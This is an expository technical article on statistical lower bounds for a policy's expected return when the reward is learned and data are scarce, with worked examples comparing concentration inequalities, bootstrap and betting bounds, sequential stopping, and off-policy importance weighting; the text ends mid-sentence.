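# Lower bounds on a policy's expected return when the reward is learned and the rollouts are few

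## What is being bounded, and the two sources of error

A policy is a rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, chooses what to do in each situation. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, rates a policy by its expected return, which is the total reward it collects in a run, averaged over all the runs it might produce. Before relying on a new policy, the people responsible may want more than an estimate of this average. They may want a lower bound, a number that the true expected return exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed, and argues for a high-confidence bound on its performance before it goes into service.

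Two sources of error make that number hard to get. Testers see only a limited number of runs, so their average can be off by chance. No instrument measures the quality of a lift, so designers have to estimate the reward from demonstrations, people's comparisons of runs, or labels, and that estimate can be wrong.

### Policies, returns and features

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The initial state is drawn from a distribution. A reward function r assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives, for every state, a probability for each action. One run of the policy yields a trajectory, or rollout, whose return is r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂)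 + …. The expected return J(π) is the mean return over the policy's trajectories.

The evaluation policy is the one whose expected return we want to bound. Sometimes the only data come from a different policy, called the behaviour policy, such as the one already in use.

Much of the work on bounds takes the reward to be a weighted sum of features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists k measurements of the state and w holds their weights. For the lifting robot, φ might record the patient's height above the bed, the speed of the movement and the pressure on the skin. The assumption costs less generality than it seems to, since a feature can be any function of the state. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, whose method is called Bayesian REX, take the features from the last hidden layer of a neural network. Summing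 along a trajectory and averaging over trajectories then gives

J(π) = w·Φ,

where Φ, the policy's feature expectations, is the vector of expected (discounted) feature totals. The policy enters only through Φ and the reward only through w. One estimate of Φ therefore serves for every reward under consideration: scoring a policy under 100,000 candidate weight vectors takes 100,000 dot products and no further rollouts.

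### The certificate and the decision

A certificate at confidence level 1 − δ is a number L, computed from data, such that

Pr(J(π) ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ

under stated assumptions. It supports a simple rule: accept the policy if L reaches a threshold c fixed in advance, and otherwise refuse. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build their algorithm around this rule, with "No Solution Found" as the output when the bound falls short. The reasoning behind it takes one line. To accept a policy whose expected return is below c, one needs L ≥ c > J(π), so the bound must have failed, and that has probability at most δ. Nothing comparable limits the opposite mistake. A good policy with too little data behind it will fail the test, so a refusal is weak evidence against the policy.

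Suppose a team runs an evaluation policy 30 times. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and under the learned reward the rollouts have a mean return of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The team sets δ = 0.05 and will deploy the policy only if the lower bound on its true expected return is at least 0.5. The mean exceeds this threshold by 0.22, so the combined allowance for the two errors can be at most 0.22. Thirty is a realistic number of rollouts. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) used 30 to estimate the feature expectations of policies for Atari video games.

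### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The probability in the definition of a certificate has two interpretations, and a bound that is valid under one may be invalid under the other.

On the frequentist reading, the true reward and the policy are fixed and the data are random. If the team collected new data many times and recomputed L each time, L would be at or below J(π) in at least 95% of the repetitions. That fraction is the bound's coverage, and anyone who knows the true mean can measure it. Thomas and colleagues did so by drawing between 20 and 2,000 samples at a time from a skewed distribution with a known mean. They computed a 95% lower bound from each set of samples and counted how often it failed, meaning that it exceeded the true mean, over 100,000 trials. A bound from a concentration inequality, which assumes little about the distribution, never failed, so it was valid but looser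 than a 95% bound needs to be. A bound from Student's t-test rarely failed with small samples, and its failure rate approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew. A bootstrap bound failed close to 5% of the time at all sample sizes.

The Bayesian reading treats the data as fixed and the reward as uncertain. It combines a prior distribution over reward functions with a model of how people produce demonstrations or preferences, which gives a posterior distribution over reward functions. Brown and colleagues evaluate the policy under many rewards sampled from this posterior and report the 5th percentile of the resulting values as the lower bound. The 95% attached to this bound is a degree of belief, so any errors in the prior or the model of people carry over to it. Even if both are right, the 5% failure rate is an average over true rewards drawn from the prior, and the bound may fail much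 more often for a particular true reward.

A finite sample from a posterior locates a percentile only roughly, which adds a small frequentist uncertainty. Brown and Niekum write α for the posterior quantile that the user cares about, and 1 − δ for the confidence that the computed value is on the safe side of that quantile. Longer computation improves 1 − δ but doesn't correct a posterior centred on the wrong rewards.

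### Evaluation with and without true rewards

In the older form of the problem, the data contain the true rewards. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses trajectories from behaviour policies, with their rewards recorded, to compute a lower bound on the expected return of an evaluation policy that has not been run. It corrects for the change of policy with importance weights, each of which is a trajectory's probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy that generated it. In the paper's advertising application, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the company's goal is clicks, the log contains the true reward, and the bound only has to account for sampling error.

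Brown and colleagues state the version without rewards, under the name "high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning". The inputs are a Markov decision process with its reward function missing, an evaluation policy, a set of demonstrations D, a level δ, and a performance statistic g, which may be the expected return. The task is to find a function ĝ of the policy and the demonstrations such that

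Pr(g(π, r) ≥ ĝ(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where r is the demonstrator's true reward, of which the data contain no sample at all. Brown and Niekum call this significantly more challenging than the version with logged rewards. The behaviour policy is now the demonstrator's own, which nobody has written down, and the demonstrations consist of states and actions only. The link from those to a number has to come from an assumption about people: that they act nearly optimally, for example, or that they prefer the better of two trajectories with a certain probability.

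### The decomposition

Write J for the evaluation policy's expected return under the true reward, Ĵ for its expected return under the learned reward, and M for the mean learned return over n rollouts, the 0.72 of the example. Adding and subtracting Ĵ gives

J − M = (J − Ĵ) + (Ĵ − M).

The difference J − Ĵ is the reward-model error, and Ĵ − M is the sampling error. With a linear reward, true weights w, learned weights ŵ, and Φₙ for the average feature totals over the n rollouts, the same identity reads

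w·Φ − ŵ·Φₙ = (w − ŵ)·Φ + ŵ·(Φ − Φₙ).

The number of rollouts appears only in the last term. Its typical size is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √n, which in the example is 0.12/√30, or about 0.022. With 3,000 rollouts it would be about 0.002, but the term (w − ŵ)·Φ would not change. If the learned reward overvalues this policy by 0.27, its true expected return is 0.45 and it should fail the test, yet more rollouts would only concentrate the estimate more tightly around 0.72. Only more information about the reward, from demonstrations, comparisons, or true labels, can help. Overvaluation is the only dangerous direction of error for a lower bound, since a learned reward that undervalues the policy makes the bound loose but leaves it valid.

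The reward-model error can be much larger than the sampling error. In the Atari game Breakout, Brown and Niekum evaluated a policy that never releases the ball and so always scores zero. Its predicted return, averaged over the plausible rewards, was 6,256, compared with 21.5 for a partly trained policy that actually scored about 44. The idle policy ran for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out, and a reward estimate that is slightly positive at every step adds up to a high return over a run that long. More rollouts would have given much the same prediction.

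### Scale and offset

Part of the reward-model error would remain even with unlimited demonstrations and comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference data, sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B at 1/(1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B))), where G is the return. Returns of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do returns of 102 and 101. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences between returns but not their absolute level. In the example, subtracting 0.3 from every return leaves all comparisons and policy rankings unchanged, but it lowers the policy's mean return from 0.72 to 0.42, below the threshold it had passed.

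Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves in the limit of infinite data:

- Demonstrations from an optimal policy determine the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, which leaves both scale and offset free.
- Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories also leave both free.
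- Preferences between lotteries over trajectories determine the return up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, and no further.
- Comparisons of whole trajectories with Bradley–Terry noise of a known level fix the scale but not the offset.

Noisy judges are more informative than perfect ones because the frequency of their mistakes reveals how large a difference in reward is, whereas a perfect judge reveals only its sign. This advantage requires knowing the noise level. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the noise has to be learned along with the reward, multiplying both by the same factor leaves every preference probability unchanged, so the preferences no longer determine the reward's scale.

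An absolute threshold therefore needs outcomes of known value. Skalse and colleagues prove one exception, which also relies on such an outcome. If the noise in people's comparisons is known and they can compare fragments of any length, including the empty fragment, the data determine the reward of every possible transition. The empty fragment has a known value because its return is zero by definition. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a zero point for language models by letting annotators reject every response. The learned reward becomes the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting them all, so a positive value means "acceptable". Fang and colleagues also recover the scale, by asking whether each response lies above two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities of 84% and 16%, then under their normal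 model its mean reward is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. In their experiments, however, they derive the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or of language-model judges. The resulting rewards are identifiable, but they are tied to another estimate rather than to independently valued outcomes.

The offset can also differ between initial states. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that, for reward models that score responses to prompts, adding a prompt-dependent constant leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged but can change any decision that pools responses across prompts. Expected return involves the same kind of pooling because it averages over initial states. If people only compare runs that begin in the same state, each initial state may have its own unknown constant, and the average of those constants is added to the bound.

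Rescaling a learned return to run from 0 to 1 does not solve any of this. Thomas and colleagues also rescale, subtracting the smallest possible return and dividing by the range, but their limits are on the true reward. In the 30-rollout example, the threshold of 0.5 is meaningful only if 0 and 1 stand for outcomes of known true value, such as a complete failure and a faultless run. We assume they do, so the remaining reward-model error is in how the learned reward ranks and spaces the outcomes in between.

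### Policy loss

Some methods avoid the offset by bounding the policy loss, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the evaluation policy under the same reward. A constant added to all returns cancels in this difference, but a scale factor remains. Brown and Niekum point out that multiplying the reward weights by a positive constant can change a nonzero loss to any positive value, so even a bound on the loss is ill-posed until the scale is fixed. They require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which makes losses finite and comparable between policies, though the unit is still a convention. In later work, they describe their bounds on return as most useful for comparing policies, since the scale of the true reward is unknown.

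A small policy loss shows that little improvement is possible, but not that the policy is good enough. If even the best policy is poor, a policy can have zero loss and still have a return far below the threshold. Bounding the policy's return therefore also requires a lower bound on the best policy's true return, on the same scale as the loss. Measured outcomes of the demonstrator can supply this bound, because the best policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator's true expected return is at least 0.8 with 97.5% confidence, and the evaluation policy's loss is at most 0.2 with 97.5% confidence. The chance that either statement fails is at most the sum of the two chances, 5%, so the evaluation policy's expected return is at least 0.6 with 95% confidence, provided that both percentages are the same kind of confidence.

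## Sampling error when the policy itself can be run

Suppose the team can run the evaluation policy and takes the reward used to score the rollouts as given, so only sampling error remains. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the returns of n independent rollouts, with mean M and standard deviation s. Let μ be the expected return under the scoring reward (Ĵ in the decomposition above). A lower bound on μ is M minus a margin for sampling error, and the methods differ in the size of this margin and in their assumptions. In the running example, n = 30, M = 0.72, s = 0.12 and δ = 0.05.

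### Hoeffding's inequality

For independent returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (1963) gives the lower bound

L = M − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If returns lie between a and b instead, the allowance is multiplied by b − a. In the example, the allowance is √(2.996/60) = 0.223, so L is 0.497, just below the threshold of 0.5.

The bound is loose because its proof allows for the largest possible variance. For any number λ, the expected value of exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²/8) is at most 1. The product of these terms over n rollouts therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Choosing the best λ and solving for μ gives the formula. The term λ²/8 is the right correction for a return that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible on this scale. The proof applies the same correction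 to a policy whose returns have a standard deviation of 0.12.

The range can also be far wider than the spread of actual returns. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach 100, and Hoeffding's allowance for 30 rollouts is 22.3. Testers also have to cut long rollouts off somewhere. Sajed, Chung and White (2018), in *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions*, bound this truncation error separately from the sampling error. In this example, the rewards after step 500 add at most 0.66 to the return. If rewards are never negative, leaving them out keeps a lower bound valid because it cannot raise the measured return. Sajed and colleagues also found that earlier studies had chosen their numbers of rollouts by intuition, from 10 per state for one physical system to 5,000 per state in a simulated benchmark.

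### Using the observed spread

If the standard deviation σ were known, Bennett's inequality would allow

L = M − σ√(2 ln(1/δ) / n) − ln(1/δ) / 3n.

With σ = 0.12 the allowance for 30 rollouts is only 0.087. But σ is unknown, and using s in its place would ignore the error in s. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that σ is at most s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at least 1 − δ. They give half of δ to this statement and half to Bennett's inequality, and a union bound yields

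L = M − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7 ln(2/δ) / 3(n − 1).

In the example the two terms are 0.060 and 0.297, so the allowance is 0.356 and L is 0.364. This is much worse than Hoeffding's bound because 30 rollouts provide almost no certain information about the variance. The upper limit on σ is 0.12 + 0.50 = 0.62, although no return between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5. Even if all 30 returns were identical, the allowance would be 0.297.

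But the last term shrinks as 1/n, faster than Hoeffding's allowance, which shrinks as 1/√n. If M and s stay the same, the empirical Bernstein bound becomes tighter than Hoeffding's at 94 rollouts. At 1,000 rollouts, its allowance is 0.019 and Hoeffding's is 0.039.

### Student's t and the bootstrap

Most experimenters would use a much smaller allowance. The bound from Student's t is

L = M − t·s/√n,

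where t is the 95th percentile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, or 1.699 for 30 rollouts. The allowance is 0.037 and L is 0.683. The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is exactly true only if the returns themselves are normal and becomes approximately true as n grows.

The bootstrap gives a lower bound without assuming a normal distribution, though it does assume that the sample resembles the distribution it came from. It draws n returns from the observed n with replacement, records their mean, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 5th percentile of the means as the bound. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses 10,000 such resamples to compute intervals for the success rates of robot policies. In the running example, the bootstrap bound would be about 0.685.

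Both assumptions fail for a policy with rare catastrophes. For example, a policy might return between 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary rollouts, with a mean of 0.72, but fail completely and return 0 on 2% of rollouts. Its expected return is 0.98 × 0.72, or 0.706. The chance that 30 rollouts include no failure is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. In those samples s is tiny and the t bound is at least 0.709, which is above the true expected return, so a bound that should fail 5% of the time fails more than half the time. The bootstrap also fails on these samples, because resampling can't produce a return that isn't in the sample.

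The overstatement here is only about 0.01, since a failure can lower the return by no more than 0.72 on this scale. Suppose a failed lift injures the patient and scores −20. The expected return falls to 0.306, well below the threshold, but in 55% of samples the t bound is still above 0.7 and the team deploys the policy. Hoeffding's inequality, given the true range of −20 to 1, subtracts 4.7 from the sample mean, so the team rejects the policy. The allowance is wide because it has to cover events that 30 rollouts will probably miss.

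How reliable a t lower bound is on small samples depends on which way the returns are skewed. The t bound of Thomas and colleagues rarely failed on small samples because their distribution had a long upper tail. A sample that misses an upper tail has a mean that is too low, which is safe for a lower bound. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) tested upper bounds by drawing 10,000 samples at each sample size from three distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. At small sizes, Student's t failed more than 5% of the time for the uniform distribution and for one with a long upper tail. By symmetry, a t lower bound can fail in the same way for a policy that is usually good and occasionally disastrous. A sample that misses the disasters overstates the mean and understates the spread, and both errors raise the bound. The paper also shows a log-normal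 distribution for which the mean of 80 draws is still visibly skewed, so the common rule of thumb that 30 samples are enough is not safe.

### Bounding the whole distribution

Anderson (1969) found a way to use more of the data than the mean and still make no assumption about the distribution's shape. His method bounds the distribution function F(x), the probability that a return is at most x. The observed fraction of returns at or below x may be too low at some values of x, but with probability 1 − δ it is nowhere too low by more than ε, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n) is large enough. The worst distribution within this limit takes the highest ε share of the observed returns and moves it down to the lowest possible return. If that minimum is 0, the bound is

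L = M − ε × (the mean of the highest ε share of the returns).

Hoeffding's allowance is ε, and Anderson's would be that large only if the best returns were all 1, so for δ up to 0.5 Anderson's bound is never lower than Hoeffding's. An exact calculation also reduces ε from 0.223 to 0.218 for 30 rollouts. Anderson's allowance depends on the individual returns, but a sample with a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.12 can't have a top 22% that averages more than about 0.944. The allowance is therefore at most 0.206, so L is at least 0.514. The policy that just missed the threshold under Hoeffding's inequality passes it on the same data.

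This bound requires identically distributed returns with a known minimum, but not a known maximum. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) states it in that form for a family of risk measures that has the mean as a limiting case.

Anderson's limit has to hold at all values of x at once, which is more than a bound on the mean needs. Phan and colleagues replace it with a simulation. If F is continuous, its values at the n sorted returns behave like n sorted random numbers from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. For a lower bound their algorithm works as follows:

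1. Choose a rule, before seeing the data, that ranks possible samples from better to worse.
2. Draw n uniform random numbers, sort them, and treat them as the unknown values of F.
3. Among all samples that rank at least as high as the observed one, find the lowest mean that these values allow.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for example 10,000 times, and take the 5th percentile of the results.

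They prove that the exact version of this bound has the stated coverage for every sample size and every ranking rule. Ranking samples by Anderson's bound gives a result at least as tight as Anderson's on every sample. Ranking them by their mean square gave substantially tighter bounds in the simulations. For lower bounds, the gain is largest when the long tail is on the low side, where Student's t is also least reliable. The method has no simple formula, but computing the bound for 50 returns takes a few seconds.

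### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn the problem into a game. To test a candidate mean m, start with a capital of 1 and bet before each rollout that its return will exceed m. After a return X, multiply the capital by

1 + λ(X − m),

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/m and may depend on earlier returns but not on the next one. If the true mean is m, the expected multiplier is exactly 1 whatever the betting strategy, and if the true mean is lower, the expected multiplier is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the capital in such a game has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, a capital of 20 is therefore grounds for rejecting m, and the lower bound is the smallest m that survives.

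With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, which is half the maximum stake, the multiplier is X + 0.5, so a return of 0.72 raises the capital by 22% and a return of 0.2 cuts it by 30%. The 30 rollouts in the example turn a capital of 1 into more than 300, which comfortably rules out 0.5. Staking half the maximum against every other candidate gives L = 0.59, and L is the same to two decimals for any 30 returns with this mean and standard deviation.

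Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend stakes that grow as the estimated standard deviation falls, capped at half or three quarters of the maximum. With 30 rollouts and a cap of half, the stakes for candidates near the bound stay at the cap throughout. With 1,000 rollouts they don't, and the allowance is about 0.01.

Hoeffding's proof can also be read as a game, with exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8) as the multiplier. But unless the returns are as variable as possible, the expected multiplier is below 1 even when m is the true mean. The gambler therefore plays at unfavourable odds and rejects fewer candidate values of m. In simulations with discrete and continuous distributions of high and low variance, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtained narrower intervals from betting than from Anderson's or Maurer and Pontil's methods. They averaged each width over only five random draws, so the simulations don't measure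 coverage, which the proof establishes.

The table applies the methods to the example, assuming that the mean and standard deviation would be the same at 1,000 rollouts.

| Method | Condition on the returns | Allowance, n = 30 | Bound, n = 30 | Allowance, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 0.223 | 0.497 | 0.039 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.019 |
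| Anderson | Known minimum, identical distribution | at most 0.206 | at least 0.514 | at most 0.039 |
| Betting | Known minimum | 0.13 | 0.59 | about 0.01 |
| Student's t | Nearly normal sample mean | 0.037 | 0.683 | 0.006 |
| Bootstrap | Sample resembles the distribution | about 0.035 | about 0.685 | about 0.006 |

Betting leaves a margin of 0.09 for reward-model error before the certificate drops below the threshold, while Hoeffding's inequality leaves no margin. The team has to pick its method before it sees the returns, because reporting the highest of several bounds makes it more likely that the reported bound is too high. It can still replace Hoeffding's bound with Anderson's afterward, because Anderson's is never lower and carries the full guarantee by itself.

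### Success rates in tests of robots and language models

Many tests record only success or failure. The distribution of the number of successes depends on a single unknown, the success rate, which can be bounded exactly. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the success rate at which the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one is δ. If all n trials succeed, the bound is δ^(1/n). When returns can only be 0 or 1 and the ranking rule is the sample mean, the bound of Phan and colleagues reduces to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

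Even exact bounds are wide at the sample sizes common in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that 20 successes in 20 trials give a two-sided 95% interval for the success rate with a lower limit of 83.2%. For 38 successes in 50 trials, a randomised refinement of Clopper–Pearson gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 64.1%, compared with 58.7% from Hoeffding's inequality. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The survey also warns that trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. Correlated trials carry less information than the same number of independent trials, and the formulas above do not correct for this. The betting method remains valid under some dependence, but only if the expected value of each return, given all the earlier ones, is still μ.

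*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates from 10 trials with Wilson intervals, whose endpoints are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nine successes in 10 give an interval from 0.60 to 0.98, and 10 in 10 give one from 0.72 to 1. The usual normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give 10 successes in 10 an interval of zero width at 100%, and so would the bootstrap.

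The same problem affects tests of language models on small sets of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated such tests with 100 true performance levels drawn from a prior distribution. At small sample sizes, only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage. But this coverage is again averaged over a prior. A policy with a true success rate of 70% succeeds in all of 10 trials with probability 2.8%. The Wilson interval then starts at 0.72 and excludes the true rate, although a two-sided 95% interval should miss on that side at most 2.5% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.69 and includes the true rate.

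When real trials are expensive, a simulator can supply more data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to construct valid confidence intervals for a robot policy's real mean score.

### Stopping when the bound looks good

The guarantee for Hoeffding's bound applies to a number of rollouts fixed in advance. In the example, the bound is 0.497 after 30 rollouts, and one more rollout with a return of 0.72 would raise it to 0.5002, so the team has a reason to run one more. If the team recomputes the bound after each rollout and stops when the bound passes the threshold, it will certify a bad policy if any one of the bounds is too high, and the probability of that can exceed δ.

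*CORE-RL* (2026), which uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify the failure rates of trained policies, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. By the same method, 77 episodes with one failure are also enough. Suppose a team certifies a policy if 45 episodes produce no failures but, if exactly one fails, runs 32 more and certifies the policy if none of those fail. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes at the first check with probability 9.9% and at the second with probability 4.6%. The total is 14.5%, although either check alone would keep the error below 10%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes adaptively when early results are promising, which raises the error rate in the same way if the bound assumes a fixed sample size. If the team can keep adding episodes indefinitely and μ exactly equals the threshold,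 an error is certain, because the fluctuations of M eventually exceed any allowance that shrinks as 1/√n.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … such that

Pr(Lₜ ≤ μ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because all the bounds hold simultaneously, the team may stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to divide δ among the checks, for instance by using Hoeffding's inequality with δ/(n(n + 1)) after n rollouts, since these shares sum to δ. The allowance at 31 rollouts then rises from 0.22 to 0.40, and a policy with a steady mean of 0.72 needs 132 rollouts to pass.

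EBGStop, a stopping rule that Mnih and colleagues proposed in 2008, reduces how much repeated looks loosen the bound. According to *LeapsAndBounds* (2018), it applies Bernstein bounds at exponentially increasing sample sizes, so far fewer looks have to share δ. Its allowances also adapt to the observed variance. According to *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), the goal of the work on empirical Bernstein stopping was to stop once the estimate was within a chosen percentage of the true mean. A team with a fixed threshold can use the same bounds but stop when L reaches that threshold. However, the rule is weak with small samples because the empirical Bernstein bound is. In the example, that bound would need 51 rollouts to certify 0.5 even if the team looked only once.

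With betting, the team doesn't have to divide δ across checks, because Ville's inequality already ensures that the probability of the capital ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ if the true mean is the one being bet against. The team can check after every rollout and keep the highest bound so far. In the running example, if returns keep the same mean and spread, the capital bet against a mean of 0.5 passes 20 after about 16 rollouts, and the team can stop there.

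## Sampling error when the data come from another policy

Sometimes the evaluation policy can't be run before deciding whether to deploy it. For example, a hospital may refuse to use a new lifting policy on patients without a certificate, so the only data are logs of the policy already in use, the behaviour policy. The target is still μ, the evaluation policy's expected return under the scoring reward, but the average return in the logs estimates the behaviour policy's expected return. Correcting for the change of policy adds sampling error that can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

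### Importance weights

Write π for the evaluation policy and β for the behaviour policy. A trajectory's probability is the product of the initial state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each move to a new state. Dividing the probability under π by the probability under β cancels everything except the actions. This leaves the importance weight

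w = [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/β(a_H|s_H)]

for a trajectory of H steps. Nobody needs to know how the environment works to compute it. If G is the trajectory's return, the average of wG over the behaviour policy's trajectories τ is

Σ β(τ) × [π(τ)/β(τ)] × G(τ) = Σ π(τ) G(τ) = μ,

so each logged trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of μ.

The calculation requires the behaviour policy's true action probabilities. If a team has to estimate them and overstates each ratio by 5%, a 20-step weight is too large by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or 2.65, and so is the estimate of μ. The behaviour policy must also sometimes take every action that the evaluation policy might take. Otherwise, some of the evaluation policy's trajectories can never appear in the log, and the sum above counts their returns as zero. Thomas and colleagues show that a lower bound still holds in this case if returns are never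 negative, because zero is then the lowest possible return. If a missing trajectory could injure the patient and score −20, counting it as zero would make the bound too high.

Weighting each reward separately reduces the noise. The reward at step t can't depend on later actions, and the ratios for those actions average 1 whatever happened before, so one can drop them without changing the expected value. The result is per-decision importance sampling, which estimates μ by

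w₁r₁ + γw₂r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)w_H r_H,

where wₜ is now the product of the first t ratios only. Suppose a lift takes 20 steps, each worth at most 1/20, and no ratio exceeds 2. The largest possible weighted return is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, if the whole return carries the full weight. With per-decision weights it is (2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰)/20, about 104,858. If the only reward comes at the end of the lift, the two estimates are identical.

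### How large weights affect the bounds

Suppose the robot chooses between two actions at each of the 20 steps. The behaviour policy takes each with probability 0.5, and the evaluation policy is deterministic. A logged trajectory has a weight of 1,048,576 if all 20 actions match the evaluation policy's choices, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a match is 1 in 1,048,576, so a log of 1,000 lifts almost certainly contains none, in which case the estimate is 0.

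Hoeffding's allowance is proportional to the range. For an allowance of 0.1 at 95% confidence it requires

n = 1,048,576² × ln(20) / (2 × 0.1²),

or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ trajectories. If the team could run the evaluation policy itself, 150 would be enough.

Less extreme policies can also produce large weights. An evaluation policy that takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 has ratios of 1.8 and 0.2, and its largest weight is still 127,482. With a probability of 0.6, the largest weight is 38. In some problems the weights have no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. This happens when both policies draw a continuous action, such as a motor force, from normal distributions with the same variance but different means.

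### Truncating the weighted returns

Very large weighted returns are possible but rare, and a lower bound stays valid if they are reduced. Thomas and colleagues choose a cut-off c and replace each weighted return X with Y, the smaller of X and c. Y is never larger than X, so its expected value is at most μ, and any valid lower bound on that expected value is also a valid lower bound on μ. Because Y lies between 0 and c, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to the truncated values, with its last term multiplied by c.

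A high cut-off makes that term large, while a low one discards too much of the mean. As with the choice of method, the team must choose the cut-off c without looking at the data that go into the bound. Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose it. They use these to estimate the mean and variance at each possible c, predict the bound that the remaining trajectories would give, and take the c with the highest predicted bound. They call this scheme ad hoc, but it affects only how tight the bound is, not whether it is valid.

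One study compared four inequalities on 100,000 logged trajectories from a simplified version of mountain car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Each trajectory had at most 20 steps. The weighted returns had a mean of 0.191, and the largest was about 316, although the largest possible value exceeded a billion.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound on expected return |
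|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein with truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Returns in this task lie between 0 and 1, so the last two bounds are uninformative. Anderson's bound does better because it doesn't depend on the largest possible value. But it requires identically distributed data, so it can't be used with logs from several behaviour policies, whereas the truncated bound allows a different cut-off for each trajectory. The best cut-off was around 100, which makes the term that depends on the range about 0.009.

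Their second test used a simulator of visitors to a large company's website, which they fitted to real data. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement for up to 20 steps, and the return was the number of clicks. The behaviour policy's expected return was about 0.0765 and the evaluation policy's about 0.086. With 2 million logged trajectories, the truncated bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with up to 20 million trajectories.

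Two million trajectories is manageable for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for a hospital robot. According to the paper, the experimenters gathered the extra 3 million trajectories because the first bound showed only a small gain, so they should have split δ between the two bounds.

Importance weighting typically produces huge ranges. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) reports that they can be on the order of 10¹⁰, citing *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Truncating from above supports only lower bounds, but the same method can give an upper bound when the return G is between 0 and 1. To get it, a team bounds the expected value of 1 − G from below and subtracts the result from 1.

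*New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) tests two rules for choosing where to truncate importance weights, using a task with a single decision, naming one of 26 letters. Truncating with either rule gave more accurate estimates of the target policy's value than leaving the weights untruncated, but more accurate estimates do not necessarily improve a bound's coverage.

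### Bounds from the variance of the weights

The mean squared weight is often far smaller than the square of the largest weight. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, build a bound on it. They call this quantity d₂, and its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how different two distributions are. For returns between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted return is at most d₂. Cantelli's inequality, which limits one-sided deviations using only the variance, then gives

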